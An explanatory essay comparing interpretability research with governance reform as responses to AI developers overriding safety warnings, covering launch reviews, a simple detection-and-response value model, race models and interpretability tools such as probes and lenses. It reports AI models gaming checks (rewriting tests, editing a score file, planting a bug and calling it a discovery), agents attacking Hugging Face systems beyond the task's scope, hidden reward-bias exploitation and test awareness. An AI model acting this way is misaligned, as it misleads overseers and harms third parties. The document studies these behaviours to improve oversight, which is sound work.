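# Interpretability research or governance reform when AI developers override safety warnings

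## From warning to launch decision

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangers before release, but occasionally a company goes ahead even though someone has raised a concern. If the main problem is that companies don't act on such concerns, should the next researcher or dollar in AI safety go to tools that show what happens inside a model, or to rules and outside checks that make companies act on what they already know? In a mild example from April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model even though some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

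The choice between interpretability research and governance reform depends on where warnings get lost. For a warning to stop a launch, someone or something has to detect the danger, and people have to report it and weigh it against the other evidence. Someone with the authority to stop the launch then has to decide to do so, and the organization has to carry out that decision.

### Five steps and four failures

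Suppose a company is a week away from releasing a coding assistant that sometimes, when it cannot fix a program, rewrites the program's tests so that they pass. The model picked up this behavior in training.

An automated check, an engineer trying the model out, or a customer after release might catch the habit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, lists automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators and the press among the ways an incident may come to light. If none of these catches the habit before the launch meeting, the company has a missing signal, meaning a danger that no person or tool in use had detected by the time of the decision. Sometimes this happens because nobody thought to write the right test, and sometimes because a tool exists but is used only on other activity. OpenAI's *Pacing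 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that until the summer of 2026 the company concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

Suppose an engineer does see the rewritten tests but only mentions them to a colleague, assumes another team knows, or files a ticket that nobody marks as urgent. This is an unescalated warning, one that never reaches anyone able to stop the work. Companies write procedures to prevent this. OpenAI has an incident plan that sets out how staff judge severity and which teams they notify. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on the most severe risks, lets any employee raise a concern about a breach of the policy and, within limits, ask for a summary of the test results.

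If the engineer's report reaches the decision-makers, they consider it alongside other evidence. The new model beats its predecessor on the coding benchmarks and trial users like it, while the report consists of two screenshots and a feeling that something is wrong. The decision-makers cannot tell whether the habit appears in one session in ten or one in a million. This is a weak warning because it gives them no measurement or explanation to weigh.

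Now suppose the engineer has better evidence. She has run 2,000 sessions, the model rewrote the tests in 60 of them, and she can show which kinds of task trigger this behavior. An executive who could postpone the launch reads her evidence and launches anyway. The executive has overridden the warning, but that doesn't prove recklessness. The executive may have good grounds for thinking the harm is small or easy to reverse, and a company that halted at every alarm would never release anything. Calling a warning overridden therefore leaves open whether the decision was right.

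Much of the argument comes from cases where a warning is both weak and overridden, as when executives hear a vague warning and set it aside. One observer of such a case will conclude that the company needed better instruments, while another will conclude that it needed someone with the authority to say no.

The last step is enforcement. Engineers have to end the run or hold back the model, and managers have to maintain that decision even when a rival releases something the following week. None of the four failures is unique to this step, but if the stop lapses before anyone repairs the model, the developer has in effect overridden the warning at a later date.

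In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rule meant to complete all five steps in about an hour. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the fragment of text a model produces at each step) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. The rule applies mainly to training and testing with tools, however. Launches go through a slower procedure involving more senior people.

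### What happens before a release

A large developer collects several different kinds of evidence before releasing a model, as OpenAI's May 2025 description of its process for ChatGPT shows. Automated evaluations score the model's answers to fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation. Expert testers use the model and form an impression of how it behaves, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations test whether the model helps malicious users and how it answers questions about topics such as suicide. For potentially frontier models (those at the edge of current capability), OpenAI also checks whether the release could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and has internal and external red teams attack the model to find its weaknesses. A small A/B test then gives some users the new model and compares their ratings and usage with those of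 people on the old one.

These results do not all carry the same weight in a launch decision. In the spring of 2025, the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while OpenAI measured hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception largely to track progress. It then committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence. The distinction matters when deciding where effort should go, because a company can detect a problem through a channel that has no power to delay a launch.

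OpenAI has a separate review for the gravest dangers. Its April 2025 framework covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and the "Critical" threshold when it opens an unprecedented one. Staff record the test results in a Capabilities Report. If a model crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, how well the protections work, and how much risk remains.

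The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reads these reports. It can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the protections insufficient and recommend stronger ones. The panel bases its judgement partly on test scores and also considers how sound the tests were. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of capability as a lower bound, since people may later get more out of the model than the testers did. The company also commits to writing down why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

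The chief executive or a designee signs off on a launch. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which reviews the evidence but has no power to "filibuster" and so cannot stop a launch. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise this framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required one safety review before a model could move from sandboxed research to use by employees and another before public release, so a warning may now affect decisions well before launch.

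Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also tests before release and publishes its findings. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons partly that the new model is no more capable overall than one already on general release, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions), and that the new model shows no new worrying alignment properties. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that explains its decisions to continue developing and deploying its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a report if the decision to proceed rests partly on the argument that the model adds little to risks that other developers already create.

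Both companies are moving from bare test scores towards written argument. In September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The ideal in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that AI models may not allow the same rigour.

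### Watching a model and looking inside it

Most of the evidence in these assessments is behavioural. Behavioural evaluation means giving a model tasks or conversations and scoring what it does, much as the buyer of a used car takes it for a test drive. Interpretability is the name for methods that read the model's internal computations. Its everyday counterpart is the mechanic who puts a car on a ramp and finds a brake pipe rusted almost through, though the test drive went perfectly well. (The comparison is too kind to the test drive. A car cannot recognize one, whereas a model can sometimes tell a test from real use and behave differently, a problem that researchers call evaluation awareness.)

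An AI model is a neural network, an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the network produces the right outputs. Models are hard to interpret because developers design the training but, in almost all cases, don't understand the mechanisms that result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem and reviews the branch of interpretability research that studies those mechanisms. It defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. This standard is demanding, because a plausible explanation of part of a network doesn't meet it until someone can use the explanation for one of those purposes.

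Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to study a network's internals. Researchers can reverse-engineer the network by splitting it into parts, then forming and testing a hypothesis about what each part does. Even the splitting is difficult, because a single neuron often responds to several different things. Researchers can also start with a concept, such as deception, and look for an internal pattern that goes with it, often using a probe, a simple detector trained on examples. Probes find correlations, so one that seems to detect deception may really respond to something else that happened to accompany deception in the examples.

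In the coding assistant's case, a good probe might flag the sessions in which the model is about to rewrite the tests, and reverse engineering might explain why it does so. According to the review, the field was far from most of its goals in January 2025. Some of these methods are already in use, though, and the detectors in OpenAI's 30-minute rule belong to the same family of methods as probes.

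Chain-of-thought monitoring checks the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Unlike interpretability, it examines only the model's output, and a model may leave things out of its written reasoning. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Google DeepMind hopes to use the interpretability tools it publishes to find such omissions, in its words "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state".

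### What governance reform would change

Governance reform means changing three things about how a developer decides: stop authority, pre-commitments and external accountability.

Stop authority is the formal power to halt a launch, a test or a training run. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive has this power, and the board can overrule the chief executive to order a halt. A reformer might extend stop authority to the safety panel or a regulator.

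A pre-commitment is a rule, set in advance, for what a developer will do if a stated finding appears. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists conditions for halting development among the policies' shared elements. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI committed to halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level. Under the same framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival.

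Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the world may end up less safe. It describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals and explicitly not as hard commitments. Such goals may be useful, but they are not pre-commitments, because they do not settle what the company will do after a bad result.

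External accountability means that a company has duties to outsiders, such as auditors, regulators, courts and the public, and faces consequences if it breaches them. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into reporting requirements. An authority can then hold a company to a framework that began as voluntary.

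Weaker arrangements also exist. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and that the trust must approve the company's choice of reviewers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organizations access to its internal models and systems. California sued the company over its safety record that same week. Unlike these assessors, who work under agreements that OpenAI signed, a court can impose a remedy without the company's consent.

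### The next researcher or dollar

The choice between interpretability and governance reform concerns marginal effort, meaning what one more researcher or one more dollar would achieve given everything that people are already doing. It does not ask which field matters more in total. A hospital with ten scanners and one surgeon gains little from an eleventh scanner, and nobody would infer that diagnosis matters less than surgery. The answer can also change over time, as it would once the hospital had hired enough surgeons. ("Marginal risk", which appears in both companies' policies, is a separate idea: the risk that a model adds to what others have already released.)

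Those who prioritize interpretability argue that developers cannot respond well to dangers that nobody can see or demonstrate, so further effort should go into producing better evidence of danger. Those who prioritize governance argue that developers already receive warnings but have commercial reasons to discount them, so the effort should go into making developers respond. A third position combines the two through commitments that specify a measurable finding and the action that must follow it.

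OpenAI's leaders proposed a version of the third in late 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in Greek. They called for shared limits on capability. The criteria for passing the first limit would centre on how well people can monitor the models. The proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

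## A simple model of what detection and response are worth

Two rates determine how much good a company's warnings do. The detection rate, d, is the probability that a real danger produces a warning before the launch decision. The response rate, r, is the probability that the company stops or repairs the AI model once somebody has that warning. Missing signals lower d. Unescalated, weak and overridden warnings all lower r, because in each case someone had already noticed the danger.

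### Multiplying the two rates

Let p be the probability that a new AI model carries a serious danger, and L the loss if the company launches it regardless. A company that ran no tests, or ignored every result, would face an expected loss of p·L. Testing and responding avert part of that loss:

harm averted = p·d·r·L

A small increase in d is worth p·r·L per unit, because an extra warning helps only if the company acts on it. A small increase in r is worth p·d·L per unit, because the company can act only on warnings that exist.

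A company that detects 80% of dangers and acts on 20% of its warnings averts 0.16pL. Raising detection from 80% to 90% would avert another 0.02pL, while raising response from 20% to 30% would avert another 0.08pL, four times as much. Even perfect detection would avert only another 0.04pL, while perfect response would avert another 0.64pL.

Making both improvements adds 0.11pL, which is more than the 0.10pL sum of their separate gains. The extra 0.01pL comes from dangers that the company would previously have missed, and would have ignored even if it had seen them. Detection and response are what economists call complements, because more of one makes the other more valuable. The extra gain is small here only because the improvements are small. At a company where both rates are 10%, raising either one alone to 60% adds 0.05pL, and raising both adds 0.35pL.

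With the numbers reversed (d = 0.2, r = 0.8), ten points of detection avert 0.08pL and ten points of response avert 0.02pL. So if a point of each costs the same, the money should go to whichever rate is lower. But the costs probably differ. At the first company, response is the better buy until a point of it costs more than d/r = 4 times as much as a point of detection. If detection costs $1 million a point and response costs $5 million, detection is the better buy, because $10 million buys ten points of detection, which avert 0.02pL, or two points of response, which avert 0.016pL.

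A low r may also have a cause that is fairly easy to fix. If half of all warnings reach someone with stop authority and that person acts on 40% of them, r is 0.2. Getting every warning to that person would double r without giving anyone new powers.

### Counting false alarms

The formula so far leaves out warnings about AI models that are in fact safe. Let f be the probability that a safe model triggers a warning, and C the cost of stopping a safe launch. If the company cannot tell true warnings from false ones and stops for the same share of each, the net value of its warnings is

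r[p·d·L − (1−p)·f·C]

Since r multiplies the whole bracket, a more responsive company gains more from its warnings when their value is positive and loses more when it is negative.

For example, let p = 0.1, d = 0.5, f = 0.3, L = 5 and C = 1. Out of 1,000 AI models, 100 are dangerous and 50 of those trigger a warning, but so do 270 of the 900 safe ones. Stopping for every warning prevents losses of 250 but loses 270 to false alarms. The bracket is therefore −0.02 per model, and a company that obeys all its warnings does worse than one that obeys a fifth of them. Stop authority would increase the company's losses in this case. If engineers halve the false-alarm rate, the bracket rises to 0.115, and the company benefits from obeying more of its warnings.

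In general, obeying warnings is worthwhile only when d/f, the ratio of true to false alarm rates, exceeds (1−p)C/(pL). In the example, that threshold is 1.8, and the improvement raised d/f from 1.67 to 3.33.

False alarms also change the comparison at the first company, where d = 0.8 and r = 0.2. With the same p, f, L and C, a point of response is now worth 0.0013 and a point of detection 0.0010. Response is still worth more, but the ratio is much smaller than four to one. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a point is worth 0.0018, more than either. Better instruments can therefore be the best purchase even for a company that already detects most dangers, provided they reduce its false alarms.

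This argument weakens as the stakes rise. If L is 50 instead of 5, a point of response is again worth nearly four times as much as a point of detection. But at those stakes launching by default is a mistake, because a 10% chance of losing 50 is worse than a 90% chance of forgoing 1. The company should hold the model back until it has evidence of safety, as a safety case would require. C also varies. OpenAI can accept many false alarms under its rule that teams pause suspicious training or testing within about an hour, because a short pause is far less disruptive than a postponed release.

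### When better evidence changes the response

The calculations above treat d and r as separate, but an engineer with 2,000 recorded sessions is presumably harder to ignore than one with two screenshots. Suppose each extra point of detection adds k points of response. A small gain in detection is then worth r + k·d, in units of pL, against d for the same gain in response. At the first company, this means 0.2 + 0.8k against 0.8, so if the two cost the same, detection is the better investment once k exceeds 0.75. (For a ten-point gain, the threshold falls to about 0.67, because the gains in detection and response reinforce each other.) That is a large effect to expect from better evidence, though the threshold is lower at a company whose two rates are closer together.

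Evidence that satisfies the person who gathers it may also fail to convince the decision-maker. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, simulated a manufacturer that inspects a batch of goods before a sceptical customer decides whether to accept it. The customer suspects four of the batch's 16 zones and accepts only when at least 80% sure that the batch is good. When software inspected until the manufacturer's own decision was settled, the customer accepted fewer than 1% of batches. Software trained on the customer's rule sent 96% of its first five inspections to the suspect zones and cut the manufacturer's average loss from 0.648 to 0.265. Safety researchers who want to raise r might likewise start with the launch committee's doubts. Their task would be harder, because the software could be trained on a simulated customer whose rule was known.

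Combining better evidence with legal accountability can make decisions worse. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2021) models someone, such as a doctor or an official, who must choose between a risky project and a safe alternative. They have some evidence that a court could later verify and some private judgement that it could not. If the project fails, the court decides on a punishment using only the verifiable evidence. As that evidence becomes more precise, well-meaning people become more afraid to go against it and give up projects that their full information would justify. The loss of these projects can outweigh the benefit of the better evidence. More precise private judgement always improves decisions in this model.

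A launch committee whose test results might end up in court could do the same, halting AI models that its members have good reason to think safe. In the false-alarm formula, C would then be incurred more often. Detection and accountability are complements when r just multiplies d, but they may not be when people change their decisions to avoid punishment.

### Whose losses count

A company that could choose its reaction freely would never suffer the −0.02 in the false-alarm example, because it could ignore the alarm and launch. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general result of this kind. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used an earlier definition, under which one test is more informative than another if, for any decision, it can achieve every pattern of expected losses that the other can. He showed that for two possible states, such as dangerous and safe, this holds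 exactly when adding noise to the first test's results can imitate the second test. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that with two states the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, here misses and false alarms.

The improved detector in the earlier example, with d = 0.5 and f = 0.15, is more informative in this sense than the original with f = 0.3. A company could imitate the old detector by discarding three of every 14 alarms and adding an alarm in three of every 14 silent cases, both chosen at random. Dangerous models would then trigger alarms 50% of the time and safe ones 30% of the time, as with the old detector. Since a company with the better detector can always do this and then act as it would have with the old one, the better detector cannot leave the company worse off on average, judged by its own beliefs and losses.

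The guarantee holds only if the decision-maker chooses the best action for each belief it might come to hold. Iqbal and Rainforth point out that a fixed rule, such as a legal duty to respond in a set way to a safety inspection, doesn't do this. The obedient company in the false-alarm example follows such a rule. It stops at a 15.6% chance of danger, although stopping is worthwhile only above 16.7%, so it would do better with no alarm at all. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that, under a rule based on beliefs, better evidence never raises the rule's expected loss if and only if that loss is a concave function of belief. Roughly, the rule must do at least as well on average when evidence pushes beliefs towards the extremes as when it leaves them in the middle. A pre-commitment is also a fixed rule, so a better test can lead to worse outcomes if the threshold is badly placed.

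Even with free choice, the theorem's guarantee covers only the decision-maker. Suppose an AI model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. A safe launch earns the company 1, while in a disaster the company loses 2 and outsiders lose 8. Without a test, the company doesn't launch, because it would lose 0.5 on average. With a good test (d = 0.8 and f = 0.2), a clean result lowers the chance of danger to 20%. Launching would then earn the company 0.4 on average, so it launches. Averaged over all test results, the company gains 0.2 from having the test and outsiders lose 0.8.

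But the test can hurt outsiders only if the company would not have launched without it. If the company would have launched anyway, the test can only lead it to stop more often, and outsiders benefit whenever stopping prevents a disaster. This case is probably more common under commercial pressure, so the fact that the theorem doesn't cover outsiders is a weak reason to oppose better detection, though a stronger reason to care who bears L.

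Outsiders can also lose when an interested party designs the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right, in a court where 30% of defendants are guilty. Suppose the prosecutor's investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. An incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and a judge who convicts at even odds will convict 60% of all defendants. She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, so the investigation leaves her no worse off, but three in seven innocent defendants are convicted who would otherwise have been acquitted. A developer that designs the safety tests a regulator relies on is in much the same position as the prosecutor.

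*Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) also shows that better private information does not always benefit everyone when people see one another's decisions but not the evidence behind them, as when a developer sees only that a rival has launched. Better information would always benefit everyone if people could see the earlier evidence itself, which gives developers a reason to publish test results along with launch decisions.

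### Information in a race

In one well-known model, more information makes a disaster more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

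The information in this model concerns only the teams' ability to build AI. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know neither team's capability. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve if each knows both teams' capabilities. A team that doesn't know its own capability has too little to gain from reducing safety. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk, and when both teams know that the race is close, the leader reduces its safety level to stay ahead.

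Each team in the model already knows exactly how much risk it takes on by lowering its safety level, so the result is not evidence that interpretability research is dangerous, except where a published method also reveals how capable a developer is. If anything, it shows well-informed teams taking risks they understand, even though, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, the model makes a disaster equally bad for all of them. Teams that could leave part of the damage to outsiders would have even less reason to be careful.

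Having no information is always at least as safe as having private or public information, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the leader no longer wins for certain. Public information is then riskier than private information only when small leads settle the race. When luck matters more, rivals who discover a wide gap between them relax, and this outweighs the added danger when they discover a narrow one. The paper's historical examples include the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, which rested on an overestimate of a secret Soviet programme.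 By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust between teams. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to encourage secrecy and so hinder public debate about the dangers. Hiding capability might slow a race, but outsiders will find it hard to hold a developer accountable if they cannot see what it has built.

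### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published measurements of p, d, r or f for launches of frontier AI models. Estimating d would require counting dangers that no one noticed, and estimating r would require counting warnings that never got beyond a conversation between colleagues. But researchers in medicine and other fields have counted how often people override formal alerts. L is speculative for the worst dangers, and companies that know their own C have little reason to reveal it. The cost of a point of detection or response is also unknown, as is k, the effect of better evidence on response.

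The race models have the same weakness. Enmity has no agreed scale, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to quantify how much small leads determine who wins a race. *To regulate or not* (2019), another study of AI races, gives the lack of data as its reason for using a model.

A count of past failures can sometimes show whether to invest in detection or response, without a full set of measurements. If costs are equal and we ignore false alarms and k, it is better to invest in whichever of d and r is lower. Among launches that went wrong, unheeded warnings occur in proportion to d(1−r) and missing signals in proportion to 1−d. If unheeded warnings are more common, d must be greater than 1/(2−r). Since 1/(2−r) is never less than r, d is also greater than r, and response is the better investment.

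The reverse doesn't hold, because unnoticed dangers can outnumber ignored ones even when the next point of response is worth more than the next point of detection. This happens at a company with d = 0.5 and r = 0.4, where 50 of every 100 dangers go unnoticed, the company ignores 30 and it stops 20. Any such count is also likely to be skewed toward ignored warnings, because they often leave behind an email or a witness that an unnoticed danger would not.

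## The case for investing in interpretability first

The case for investing in interpretability first starts from the possibility that executives ignore safety warnings because the evidence behind them is weak. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he suggests that people disagree so sharply about AI risk partly because nobody can see what happens inside a model. The fear that AI might learn to deceive people and seek power rested, he wrote, on "vague theoretical arguments" that some people found compelling and others laughable, and nobody had caught a model doing either. He doubted that companies would slow down under those conditions. He thought truly compelling evidence could make a slowdown "just barely possible", though, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

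The same reasoning applies to ordinary launches. Many of the warnings companies override are vague, like the testers' feeling in April 2025 that GPT-4o was slightly off. A launch committee can dismiss an impression more easily than a demonstration of what inside the model causes the behaviour. A rule such as "stop if the model is deceptive" is also of little use until someone can measure deception. And a tool that works can spread to every developer, while reformers have to persuade each company separately. Advocates expect better tools to raise both the detection rate d and the response rate r, and to cut false alarms.

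Amodei supports some regulation. He wants companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. He also wants export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two, and they could use part of that time to make interpretability work. But he thinks it is too early to legally require a "brain scan" of every model, because nobody yet knows what companies should have to do.

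Some of the evidence he was waiting for has since come from elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In written reasoning quoted by Axios, one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training afterwards. Investigators got this evidence by reading what the agents wrote, without looking inside the models, so the case for interpretability is strongest for models that don't write such things down.

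### Directions inside a model

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat a list of several thousand numbers as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and they have found that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. Most tools in this field search for such directions.

A linear probe is the simplest of them. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) builds probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers collect activations from examples that they have labelled sycophantic or not, then fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that

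probability of sycophancy = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out high for the sycophantic examples and low for the others, where h is the activation. The weights define a direction. Researchers can then push the model's activations along it and see whether the answers change, which tests whether the direction affects behaviour or merely accompanies it.

Probes take little compute and often work well. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained them to recognize prompts from users with harmful intentions. In 2025 they reported nearly perfect results, even on prompts disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training. But a probe can learn to detect the wrong thing. The harmful and harmless prompts came from two collections with small differences in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. A probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harmful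 intentions, so the team removed the differences before running the test.

A probe can only find what somebody has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find concepts that nobody has labeled in advance. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so reading the neurons one at a time doesn't work. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and is trained to reconstruct each activation accurately as a sum of just a few of them. People, or another AI model, then work out what each feature means from the text that activates it. Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

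Sparse autoencoders have produced disappointing results. On DeepMind's harmful-intent task, a probe that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than an ordinary probe on new ones, and extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they still recommend them for exploring mysterious failures, and one led them to the formatting problem. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could match them even at spotting flaws in a dataset. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial test with known features, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of them. A blogger, agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders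 bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, partly blames the automated labelling of features, which should improve as AI models get better at writing specific descriptions. That may be right, but better labels would not help with features that the autoencoder never found.

### Tracking sycophancy through training

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, turn a character trait into something a developer can track. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in plain language. Software uses the description to produce one group of responses that show the trait and another group that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

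sycophancy direction = average activation with sycophancy − average activation without it

Suppose activations contained only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in sycophantic answers and (1, 1) in the others. The difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to a length of one gives (1, 0). If the model's average activation then moves from (1.2, 4) to (2.1, 3) during training, its sycophancy score rises from 1.2 to 2.1. The change in the second number has no effect on the score.

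*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a closely related method to a whole training run. Before the run, researchers extract directions for seven traits, including sycophancy, honesty and power-seeking. They choose the layer where adding these directions changes the model's writing most without making it incoherent. At every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), they average the activations and calculate the model's position along each direction.

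The same approach can help find the cause of a problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) extracts a sycophancy direction from pairs of texts that differ only in their last token, and checks that it can steer the model both towards and away from sycophancy. The researchers then run the data from each stage of training through the model to see which datasets activate the direction most strongly. A developer who knew this could fix the data instead of just postponing the launch.

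A sycophancy score computed from the model's internals might have given OpenAI's launch committee a rising score to weigh against the GPT-4o update's favourable user ratings. But someone would still have had to think of measuring sycophancy and decide how high a score was too high. A behavioural test could also have measured it, since sycophancy shows in what a model writes. The internal method has a clearer advantage in tracing the behaviour to its source, or when a model behaves well whenever it is being checked.

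### Words that a model doesn't write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for the harder case in which the relevant reasoning doesn't appear in the model's written output. The lens translates an activation into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it produces them.

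To build the lens, researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation in a given layer would alter the model's final internal state, at that point in the text and at all later points. The answer for a single prompt would mostly reflect that prompt, so they average over a thousand prompts. This gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, which converts an internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

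lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Here W is the model's table for converting states into scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

Anthropic applied the lens to transcripts from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model had to find a bug in some code and failed, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before it had written anything that suggested deception. In another test, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

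These readings are more vivid than a tester's unease, but the transcripts already showed that the model had edited the file. The lens added evidence that the model represented its action as manipulation, which matters if the alternative explanation is an honest mistake. The lens was more useful in an experiment with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts, such as a request for a program to check credit card numbers. At the start of the model's answer to that request, the lens showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", although nothing in the request invited deception. For a version without that training, it showed "code", "request" and "prompt".

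Gurnee and colleagues say that the lens captures the model's reasoning only approximately and incompletely. Its basic form shows only concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. A bad behaviour might also become so well practised that it is automatic and leaves no trace in the lens. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

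Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences instead of lists of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic also used this method in the Opus 4.6 audit, where it revealed, among other things, that the model sometimes recognized a test without mentioning it. A committee could read such a description without any background in the field. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods of this kind may confabulate.

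### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can test whether tools like these help people discover something they don't already know by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to believe that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, have fixed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

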